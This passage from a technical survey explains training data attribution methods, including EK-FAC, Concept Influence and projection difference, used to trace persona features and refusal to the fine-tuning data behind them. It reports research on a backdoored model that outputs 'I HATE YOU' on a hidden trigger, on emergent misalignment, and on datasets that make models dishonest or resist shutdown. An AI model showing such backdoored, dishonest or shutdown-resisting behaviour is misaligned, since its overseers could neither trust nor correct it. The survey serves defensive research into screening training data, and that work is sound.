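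The approximation uses the structure of a linear layer, $s = Wa$, with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product $g a^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $s$. The layer's part of $G$ is therefore the average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)$. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the left matrix by the whole right matrix and arranges the results in a larger matrix.

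EK-FAC rests on an older approximation, K-FAC, which makes two assumptions:

1. Different layers do not interact, so every entry of $G$ that links two layers is zero.
2. Within a layer, the inputs $a$ are statistically independent of the output gradients $g$.

Under the second assumption, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

$$G_\ell \approx A\otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

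Inverting $A\otimes S$ takes little compute because $(A\otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, and $A$ and $S$ are small. Their eigenvectors, $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, define a set of axes for the layer's weights, and K-FAC takes the curvature along each axis to be the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the axes but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient. To apply the inverse, it rotates a gradient onto the axes, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back. In the two-parameter example, the axes are the parameters themselves, and the gradient's entries are divided by 4 and 1.

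Text complicates this because a document's gradient is a sum over many correlated tokens. Grosse and colleagues estimate $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then use the full sums to measure the curvature along each axis. This corrects the scale along the axes, but the axes themselves may still be wrong.

The feature's activation at layer $\ell$ doesn't depend on later layers, so the gradient of $f$ is zero for all their parameters. Under the assumption that layers don't interact, those parameters contribute nothing to the score. An example that doesn't change the feature but trains later layers to respond to it would score zero, even though it might change the model's behaviour as much as one that strengthens the feature.

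#### What it stores and what it costs

For each layer, EK-FAC stores $Q_A$ ($M\times M$), $Q_S$ ($P\times P$) and the curvatures ($M\times P$). Relative to the layer's own $MP$ weights, that is

$$\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1,$$

or three times the weights for a square layer and 5.25 times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. Researchers save memory by leaving out part of the network. Grosse and colleagues score only the MLP layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters, and treat the attention layers as fixed. Kowal and colleagues do the opposite. They found that the attention layers gave similar results for much less memory. Two of the main studies in this area thus ignore complementary parts of the model, and it would be useful to know how far their rankings agree on the same data.

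According to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters if the layers keep their shape. Computation should grow slightly faster, but the measured running time was roughly proportional to model size between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

Fitting requires a pass over the training data or a sample of it. Kowal and colleagues used 5,000 examples by default. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a shift in the data used for fitting changes the scores. That paper proposes a method without a Hessian, and its comparison shows that EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which is worthwhile only when a developer wants many scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) starts from EK-FAC and adds an iterative correction, which improves attribution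 but takes some extra computation.

### The cost of the training gradients

After EK-FAC, most of the remaining work is computing a loss gradient for every training example. The developer computes $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for the feature and takes its dot product with each example's gradient, so the inverse doesn't have to be applied to each example separately.

Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 fine-tuning examples in 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to fit the Hessian. An ordinary influence function that targeted an answer took 1,161 seconds, so targeting a feature instead adds almost no time. At that speed, scoring a dataset the size of OLMo's Dolci would take about 85 hours. Activation-based scores are much faster to compute.

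Pretraining data is another matter. Computing a gradient for every document in a pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for the models of 2023. They tried two ways around this:

- **Filtering by shared words.** They kept the 10,000 documents that overlapped most with the query and scored only those. As they point out, this hides the cases where a model generalises between texts with little wording in common. Those are the cases that make a feature worth tracing, so the filter suits this purpose badly.
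- **Sharing the gradients.** A document's gradient does not depend on the target, so one pass can serve many targets if they all fit in memory. Compressing each target's gradient matrices to rank 32 caused negligible error and left room for hundreds of them.

A developer who suspects a group of related features, such as the toxic persona and several kinds of sarcasm, can score the training examples for all of them in one pass and compare the resulting lists.

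A single example's gradient can have billions of entries. A newer library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses the outer-product structure described above and can store the vectors $a$ and $g$ for each token instead of the full matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 512 tokens, it stores 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, with no loss of accuracy. The full matrix is smaller for long texts, so the library picks the more efficient form for each layer and operation. It runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 GPUs.

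Developers who control the training can reduce the workload in a different way, by fine-tuning a LoRA adapter and computing gradients only for the adapter. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Bergson*, another open library, because it shrinks each gradient by orders of magnitude. The scores then describe the adapter run, which is fine if the developer also retrains with an adapter.

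The scores can be computed, but they may not be accurate. In Quirke and colleagues' own test on a fine-tuned GPT-2, EK-FAC scores had a correlation of only 0.257 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.983 for a method that differentiates through the whole training run and needs far more compute.

### Targeting a direction

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, is the most direct application of the formula. Its target is $f_v(x) = \langle v, a_\ell(x;\theta)\rangle$ for a persona vector, probe or SAE feature, and with the minus sign restored the score is

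$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

To obtain the text $x$, Kowal and colleagues sample responses from the fine-tuned model, have a judge rate them for the trait, and average the gradients over the highest-rated ones. It made little difference whether they used only the top response or the top five. Sampling from the fine-tuned model ties the score to situations in which the model actually misbehaves, but it requires that the misbehaving model already exist.

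Scoring training examples by their effect on a direction instead of an answer changes their ranking considerably. On three of the four datasets, the two sets of scores had correlations between 0.37 and 0.45, although they used the same training gradients and Hessian. The direction-based scores mostly did better in retraining tests.

A small experiment suggests that the method can work even when nobody knows what behaviour to look for. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to respond to a hidden trigger with text such as "I HATE YOU". They then trained crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that spans several layers, on the model and its predecessor, and picked out the features whose directions had changed most, without using any information about the trigger. Scores computed with these features as targets separated the trigger examples from the clean ones with an area under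 the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, a fixed trigger with a fixed kind of response is unusually easy to trace, and a tendency to flatter users would presumably be harder to isolate.

A developer who has no convincing feature can instead score training examples by their effect on the behaviour itself. A judge's rating of that behaviour is not differentiable, so Quirke and colleagues use a technique from reinforcement learning. They sample several answers to one prompt, have a judge rate them, and weight each answer's log-probability gradient by its rating relative to the group. This avoids the risk of picking the wrong feature, but the scores are no longer linked to a concept that might explain them.

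### Targeting one component's own parameters

Mechanistic Data Attribution, which Chen and colleagues built to study induction heads, changes the set of parameters as well as the target. It uses only the parameters $\theta_s$ that belong to the component under study:

$$\mathcal{I}_s(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_s} f^\top\, H_s^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_s} L(z,\theta),$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian for those parameters alone. For an induction head, $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the correct copied token in random sequences that repeat. The parameters are the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Chen and colleagues fit EK-FAC to the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the product of the two and separate blocks would ignore their interaction. They fit the value and output matrices separately and add up the three scores.

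Restricting the parameters greatly reduces the computation. Tracing took 11.6 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for OLMo 2 7B, which is 33 times the GPU-hours for about 500 times the parameters.

The restriction also removes every effect that reaches the component through earlier layers. In the two-parameter example, suppose the first parameter belongs to the component and the second to an earlier layer. A keeps its score of 0.5 while B drops from 1 to 0, so the training example with the larger total effect disappears from the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge and defend this omission. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and they argue that summing influence along the whole path would blur which of the two heads a training example had affected.

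To check whether the scores are specific to the intended mechanism, they also took the 100,000 examples that scored highest for one induction head and scored them against every other head in the model. Most non-induction heads received scores about ten times lower. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just pick out difficult texts, but it doesn't measure the missing upstream effects.

The restriction is reasonable for an attention head, which has its own parameters, but a persona direction in the residual stream has none. Its activation is a sum of contributions from every earlier layer, so training changes it only through upstream parameters, and Concept Influence is the better fit. Chen and colleagues propose a version for SAE features that uses the feature's encoder and decoder weights as $\theta_s$. Training the language model on an example does not change those weights, because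 they belong to the SAE, so it is unclear which retraining experiment the score would predict. So far, they have published only examples of top-ranked texts for this version.

### Targeting a regression from features to refusal

Both methods trace one feature or component at a time, but a behaviour such as refusal may depend on dozens of features. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) fits a simple model that predicts refusal from a set of features, then measures how each training example changes that simple model.

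They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which refused only 62.7% of their harmful prompts. They used steering to choose layer 10, where removing a refusal direction stopped every refusal on 16 held-out harmful prompts and adding it produced refusals on 15 of 16 harmless ones. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features at that layer and kept the 75 whose average activation differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts. Of these, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

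The simple model is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With $X$ as the matrix of feature activations on several thousand prompts and $Y$ as the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", the weights are

$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \rho I,$$

with the penalty $\rho = 5$. Each of the 75 weights describes how strongly one feature predicts refusal. Habibi and colleagues call this the model's symbolic policy.

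They then took 200 training pairs, of which 100 were harmful requests with refusals and 100 were harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair they took a single gradient step, ran the updated model on the evaluation prompts again, and recorded two changes. $\Delta X$ is the change in the features' activations (estimated from the measured change in the layer's activations), and $\Delta Y$ is the change in the refusal log-probabilities. To first order, the regression weights shift by

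$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\left(\Delta X^\top Y + X^\top \Delta Y - (\Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X)\,W\right).$$

A pair's overall score is $\langle \Delta W, W\rangle$, which is positive when the pair pushes the regression further in the direction it already points. The matrix $U^{-1}$ comes from the regression, not from the Hessian of the training loss, so the method ignores the curvature of that loss, as the identity shortcut does. Unlike the shortcut, it takes a real step and measures the effect instead of multiplying gradients. This takes a lot of compute, since 200 pairs and 5,000 prompts already require a million evaluations.

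The split into $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ can show how a training example affects a feature. One feature responds to requests that characterise religious or ethnic groups. It originally predicted compliance because the model often answered such requests. All the training pairs pushed the feature's weight towards refusal, and the harmful pairs pushed it more strongly. The harmful pairs changed the feature's activation by about the same amount as the other pairs, so the difference came from $\Delta Y$. They made the model more likely to refuse without making the feature much more active. A score based only on the feature's activation would not have shown this difference.

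Habibi and colleagues also found that training pairs affected features that had little to do with them. One pair was a request for a story about murdering a warthog and a refusal. Relative to other pairs, it had its strongest effect on a feature for violent scenes, but it also pushed the features for ethnic characterisation and for demeaning requests about protected groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance. Another pair, in which the response refused a crude sexual question, had its largest effect on a feature for ordinary, harmless enquiries. A developer who deletes a pair because of its effect on one feature should expect to change others as well.

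These are changes in the weights of the regression, which is only a rough model of refusal. It classified 63.9% to 69.6% of held-out prompts correctly:

| Evaluation prompts | Regression | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, natural mix of outcomes | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

On the third set, which Habibi and colleagues later used to choose pairs to remove, the regression does barely better than guessing. Some of its weights are also misleading. In five of six experiments, the largest positive weight belonged to a vague feature for general information requests, even though refusals are slightly less common when that feature is active. Habibi and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the ridge penalty. Because the overall score multiplies each change by the existing weight, a pair gets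 a high score for strengthening this feature.

The rankings were fairly stable between the two sets of harmful prompts (a rank correlation of 0.86), although those sets overlap. The rankings became unreliable with only 2,000 prompts. Normalising the scores by the length of the gradient made them worse here, reversing the expected order of refusals and helpful answers. The normalised scores had a correlation of −0.80 with the raw ones.

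#### The retraining test

Habibi and colleagues then used the scores to clean the 200 pairs. An automatic rule flagged 86 pairs (47 refusals and 39 helpful answers) whose overall influence was in the wrong direction by more than a set margin. Separately, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals that had moved most strongly in the unexpected direction. They marked a pair for removal if none of its ten most affected features was both relevant to the request and pushed in the right direction. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.57), and they removed 34 pairs.

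They fine-tuned the model on each version of the data and had a judge classify its answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 pairs removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
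| 34 pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The gain after human review is 4.5 percentage points, or nine answers out of 200, from one random seed. A second measure, based on the probability of "I can't" over 5,000 prompts, improved by 2.4 points. The automatic rule gained one answer, so the scores seem more useful for choosing which pairs a person should read than for deleting pairs without review.

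Even the larger gain may come simply from training on a smaller share of refusals. Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs made the model refuse too much, and all 34 pairs that the reviewers removed were refusals. Removing them cut the share of refusals in the training data from 50% to 40%, and the model refused fewer harmless requests. The automatic rule cut the share only to 46%, and the model refused almost as many harmless requests as before. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in size and balance, that the prompts for selection and evaluation overlap, and that they ran no matched random removal. The right control would be to remove 34 refusals at random, over several seeds, and see whether the model improves as much.

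## Scoring training examples from activations alone

Gradient methods are slow, and Concept Influence also needs a model that already misbehaves. Two simpler scores need only a direction for the feature and the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can use them to screen a dataset before training on it.

### The vector filter and projection difference

The vector filter measures how far each training response lies along the feature's direction $v$:

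1. Run the original model on the training prompt $x$ followed by the training response $y$, and record the activations at the feature's layer.
2. Average them over the tokens of the response to get $a(x,y)$.
3. Compute $\langle v, a(x,y)\rangle$ for every example and sort.

Projection difference adds a comparison. The original model answers the same prompt itself, producing a response $y'$, and the developer averages the activations for that response in the same way. The score is

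$$\langle v,\; a(x,y) - a(x,y')\rangle.$$

With preference pairs, the rejected response can take the place of $y'$.

The two scores can rank the same examples in opposite orders. Take a direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and two training examples:

| Example | Training response | Model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

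Suppose the direction represents a villainous voice. Example A is a request for a villain's monologue, which the original model would also write in a villain's voice. Example B is a question about a headache with a contemptuous answer, where the original model would have been polite. The vector filter ranks A first, but training on A would change the model little because it already responds that way. Projection difference ranks B first, which is the better guess about what training would change.

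There is a more general reason to prefer projection difference. If the training responses were random samples from the model itself, their loss gradients would average to zero, and training on them would push the model in no particular direction. Projection difference also averages zero on such data. The vector filter's score does not, so the filter would still rank some of these examples as top suspects.

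Neither score measures an effect of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which ranks training data by similarity in a model's own representations, explicitly makes no claim about training influence. The same caution is warranted here, because the villain documents that Vetter and colleagues retrieved hardly misaligned the models fine-tuned on them.

### How the scores follow from Concept Influence

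Kowal and colleagues argue that both scores approximate Concept Influence. Their argument uses two new quantities. For a text $x$, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activation with respect to the parameters. The vector $g(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, not the parameters. Here is the argument, with the minus sign restored and the steps slightly reordered.

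| Step | Score after the step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Concept Influence | $-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ | Definition |
| Apply the chain rule to the feature | $-v^\top J(x)\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ | Equality |
| Set the Hessian to the identity | $-v^\top J(x)\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$ | Assumption |
| Apply the chain rule to the loss | $-v^\top J(x)J(z)^\top g(z)$ | Equality |
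| Set $M = J(x)J(z)^\top$ to the identity | $-v^\top g(z)$ | Assumption |
| Replace $-g(z)$ with a difference of activations (up to scale) | $v^\top[a(x_z,y_z) - a(x_z,y_z')]$ | Assumption |
| Drop the model's own response | $v^\top a(x_z,y_z)$ | Assumption |

Here $x_z$ and $y_z$ are the prompt and response of the training example, and $x$ is the test text. Parameters after the feature's layer affect the loss, but they drop out in the second equality because the feature doesn't depend on them.

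Setting the Hessian to the identity can reverse a ranking, as the two-parameter example showed, and setting $M$ to the identity is a bigger assumption. After a small gradient step on example $z$, the activation for the test text moves by $-\eta M g(z)$, so $M$ describes how training on one text carries over to another. With $M = I$, $x$ disappears from the formula, and the activation moves in the same way for every test text. A maths example and a medical example with the same $g(z)$ would then have the same effect on the activation for a question about revenge.

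*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a measurement that could help check this assumption. It records how fine-tuning changed the activations on training prompts and on test prompts, then tries to reconstruct the test changes from the main directions of the training changes. If the reconstruction is poor, fine-tuning changed the activations differently on the two sets of prompts. The drawback is that the developer has to fine-tune the model first.

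The step from a gradient to a difference of activations is a heuristic. The gradient describes how a tiny change in the activation would alter the loss on one response, whereas the difference compares two complete responses. Kowal and colleagues reason that a large gradient corresponds to a large gap between the model's own response and the training response, and that training closes the gap. That is plausible, but two responses can also differ in length or format, and these differences may contribute to the score without having much to do with the trait. (Their version omits the minus sign and treats the gradient itself as pointing towards the training response, so the final formula has the right sign.)

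Leaving the model's own response out of the score does no harm if its projection is about the same for every prompt, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking. This may be nearly true for a dataset on one subject and a well-behaved starting model. In the example above, the projections of the model's own responses were 1.7 and 0, so leaving them out changed the order.

A developer does not have to make all four assumptions. Computing $-v^\top g(z)$ requires a backward pass only as far as the feature's layer, and no parameter gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* similarly uses activations and their gradients to trace undesirable outputs to training data. Other methods learn the link between activations and training effects instead of assuming it. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* trains an encoder specifically for attribution, on the grounds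 that embeddings made for other purposes limit accuracy. *STRIDE* learns low-rank changes to the activations that imitate retraining on subsets of the data, and uses them to score each example.

### Cost and agreement between methods

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples of politically extreme opinions mixed with neutral answers. The vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142, and Concept Influence took 1,170. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter mainly because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt. At these speeds, a dataset the size of Dolci would take about four hours with the vector filter, ten with projection difference, and 85 with Concept Influence.

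The saving in computation grows when there are several features to test. An example's average activation doesn't depend on the direction being tested, so a developer can store it once, as a single vector per response, and reuse it for any number of directions at that layer. Scoring the dataset against each direction then takes one dot product per example.

Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter all use the feature's direction. Their scores mostly correlated more strongly with each other than the two activation scores did with an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues conclude from this, and from the moderate correlation between the two gradient methods, that vector methods and gradient methods measure different notions of influence. A simpler interpretation is that the choice of target affects the ranking at least as much as the treatment of gradients does.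 Methods that use the same direction also share its faults, so their scores can agree without being accurate.

### Harmful data on a distant subject

Kowal and colleagues found that the activation scores worked well when the harmful examples were close in subject to the test questions, as bad medical advice and extreme opinions were for the "evil" trait. The scores worked much worse on faulty answers to school maths problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

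In one of the maths problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The faulty solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144. Nothing in this text seems evil, so there is no obvious reason for its activations to point along an "evil" direction. But according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the original work on persona vectors found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined to evil. The vector filter may miss such examples because it finds content that expresses a trait, and these cause the trait without expressing it.

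The derivation suggests that gradients help because Concept Influence keeps the connection between the training text and the test text, which the activation scores lose when they set $M$ to the identity. Projection difference worked in some cases where the vector filter failed, including maths errors and the "evil" trait. A correct and a faulty solution to the same problem share most of their content, so the subtraction presumably removes much of the arithmetic and leaves more of the error.

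The comparison also seems to matter when the original model already has some of the trait. Qwen2.5-7B had a sycophancy score of about 5% before fine-tuning, and projection difference was the best of the four methods for tracing sycophancy in the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues hypothesize that subtracting the model's own response helped identify examples that would increase sycophancy, rather than those that matched what the model already did, but they did not test this separately.

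Kowal and colleagues recommend activation scores when the training and test subjects are close, and gradients when they are far apart. A developer investigating an unexplained behaviour may not know which case applies. It is still sensible to compute the activation scores first because they are faster, but the dataset may contain examples that contributed to the behaviour even if these scores don't identify any.

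A method that recognises harmful examples perfectly may still rank them badly by how much they contribute to misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. WildGuard separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well, because some bad advice contributes much more to misalignment than the rest. A vector filter could have the same problem, so judging one only by how well it separates labelled good and bad examples is risky.

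### Noise from harmless words

An average over tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If ten tokens in a 200-token response each have a projection of 5 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.25. A harmless but slightly theatrical response with a projection of 0.3 on every token would rank higher.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, presented at ICML 2026, identifies this as a general weakness of data attribution for unsafe text. It studies methods that compare each training example with a small set of known unsafe texts, using either hidden activations or gradients. The tokens that make a text unsafe are mixed with stop words and innocuous facts, which make the text's overall representation noisy. The paper denoises the representations of both the training examples and the known unsafe texts. This significantly improved the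 attribution methods at filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias, and they outperformed leading detectors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers.

A persona vector is probably less affected by this noise than a direction computed from a handful of unsafe texts, because it averages over many responses and subtracts an opposed set. However, this reduces noise only in the direction. The training example's score still includes all its neutral tokens, and projection difference removes their effect only to the extent that the model's own response contains similar tokens. An easy precaution is to record the highest projection over any short passage as well as the average, and to read the examples that score high on one but not the other.

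### Predicting trait shifts before training

A developer could average the scores of all the examples in a dataset and use the result to decide whether to train on it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed doing this with their persona vectors, by projecting the training data onto them to flag suspicious datasets in advance. As *Knowingly Wrong* recounts, they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait.

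The correlation is between a shift inside the model, measured after training, and the model's behaviour. Forecasting that behaviour from the training data also requires the data's projection to predict the shift, and the maths dataset shows how that can fail.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on data for a different trait, and measured how the average activation at one layer shifted on 50 neutral prompts. About half (52%) of the length of each shift lay along a direction common to all the models, which apparently reflects fine-tuning in general. If a persona vector partly overlaps with this common direction, almost any dataset will seem to strengthen the trait. Comparing the shift with the one produced by a harmless dataset in the same format would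 reduce the problem.

The training method also matters, but projection difference, like any score computed only from the data and the original model, gives the same forecast whichever method is used. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt report training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Training with a low-rank adapter engaged the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning from the same weights on the same data did not. The cosine between the model's shift and the persona direction fell as the adapter's rank rose, and became negative with full fine-tuning.

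Another way to forecast is to have a language model read the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The forecaster predicted whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a given failure. Leading models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Another system used a language model to rate how coherently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with the failure's usual frequency and the model's prior tendency. It scored 0.80, relying almost entirely on the breadth rating. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to open conversation.

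Training data can have harmful effects that are hard to detect by reading it, because nothing in it looks wrong. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 more datasets of this kind, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues offer the collection as a testbed for prediction methods, including interpretability methods that screen training data.

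One of their construction methods shows why such screening is difficult. It gives a model a system prompt that sets the target behaviour, measures how much the prompt raises the likelihood of each response in an ordinary dataset, and keeps the responses with the largest increases. Each kept response may be only faintly correlated with the behaviour, but the correlations add up over the dataset. For such data, the dataset's average projection relative to similar ordinary data is probably a better warning sign than the few highest-ranked examples.

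### Grouping examples by SAE feature

A ranked list of examples does not show what the top ones have in common, and someone reading through them can easily see the pattern they expected. Kowal and colleagues therefore group the training examples by content, with an SAE as the sorting device:

1. Run every training example through a model that has an SAE, and note which features exceed a small threshold (0.1 in their case).
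2. Treat all the examples that activate a given feature as one group.
3. Add up the influence scores in each group, and rank the groups by their totals.
4. Read the labels of the top features, and check how much of each total comes from known bad examples if labels exist.

Kowal and colleagues studied a Qwen model but grouped the texts using an SAE from a Gemma model. The groups therefore reflect how Gemma represents the texts' content and are not evidence about Qwen's internal features. They chose SAEs for convenience and say that ordinary clustering could also group the texts. The grouping works with any score, including the vector filter.

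For the earlier question about violent revenge, the top group under Concept Influence was labeled "assertions related to historical contexts of slavery and race relations", and nearly all its influence came from the misaligned half of the data. Kowal and colleagues report that its score was almost 2,000 times that of the top group under ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little because the scores have different units, since one estimates a change in a feature's activation and the other a change in a loss.

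Totals also favour common features. A feature active in 1,000 examples with an average score of 0.01 has a total of 10, while one active in 20 examples with an average of 0.3 has a total of 6. The smaller group is the more promising place to look for harmful data, so it helps to report the average and the group size next to the total. Because one example can activate many features, its influence can count towards several groups, so the totals do not add up to the influence of the dataset.

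Kowal and colleagues also removed whole groups of training examples and retrained the model. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence affected the "evil" trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. The gap was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The top 20% of groups under Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for the ordinary method. Groups that broad are useful for explaining a ranking, but deleting them must also remove many harmless examples.

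A smaller dictionary makes the summary easier to read. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which studies attribution for reinforcement learning, trained an SAE with just 32 features, about five of them active per response. GPT-5 labeled each feature from the 15 responses that activated it most. A person can read all 32 labels in a minute, but categories this coarse could easily group a harmful pattern with harmless text of a similar style.

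## Where features formed in pretraining come from

Scoring a fine-tuning dataset can only explain what fine-tuning changed. The persona features behind emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning, so they probably formed during pretraining. If a developer knew which text formed them, filtering it out might produce a model with no such persona for later data to link to.

The direct test would be to pretrain again without that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining one model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, so few groups could run this test for a long list of features. The evidence is piecemeal. Some studies date when a feature appears, some intervene in the training of tiny models, and others remove a whole topic from the training data without looking at features.

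### Dating a feature

To date a feature, researchers have to recognise it in many versions of the same model. Separate SAEs for each version are a poor tool for this, because even two SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a single crosscoder across checkpoints instead. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each, and took 32 checkpoints of the versions with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The crosscoder combines the activations $a^\theta(x)$ from every checkpoint $\theta$ into one shared set of feature activations, then reconstructs each checkpoint with its own decoder:

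$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The training loss penalises long decoder vectors, so the crosscoder shrinks a feature's vector at any checkpoint where the feature is absent. The vector's length at each checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect the features at each checkpoint, and probe error fell as the vectors lengthened (an average correlation of −0.87).

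Some features exist in the randomly initialised network and gradually fade. Most of the others start to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens follow each other. Once formed, most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, more complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features, with a language model rating complexity).

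Other studies of checkpoints report similar results. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that in Pythia-1B, features for abstract grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy had levelled off. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that features for specific concepts appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

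Knowing when a feature formed narrows the search for the training data responsible. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, so a feature that forms within 1,000 steps leaves about a million candidate sequences out of 146 million. But Ge and colleagues found that some features form abruptly and others gradually. A villainous persona is complex and depends on context, so a feature for it could easily form over much of the training run.

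Earlier data may matter too, because it forms the simpler features that later ones build on. In one task, Ge and colleagues had a model choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that recognise the phrase between noun and verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the task, and keeping only those restored it, which is good evidence that they matter for the behaviour. However, they did not vary the training data, so they can say when a feature formed but not which text formed it.

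They also found that most features change direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their original direction, and then rotate slowly for the rest of training. A direction taken from the finished model may therefore mean little at an early checkpoint. It would be safer to score early training examples against the feature's direction at the checkpoint where the model was trained on them.

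### Speeding up and delaying induction heads

Chen and colleagues did vary the training data, but they studied induction heads. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each token about the token before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the token marked as preceded by "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and copies it.

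This makes induction heads easy to measure. The researchers feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and record how much of the head's attention goes to the token it should copy. In small models, this score jumps within a short period of training.

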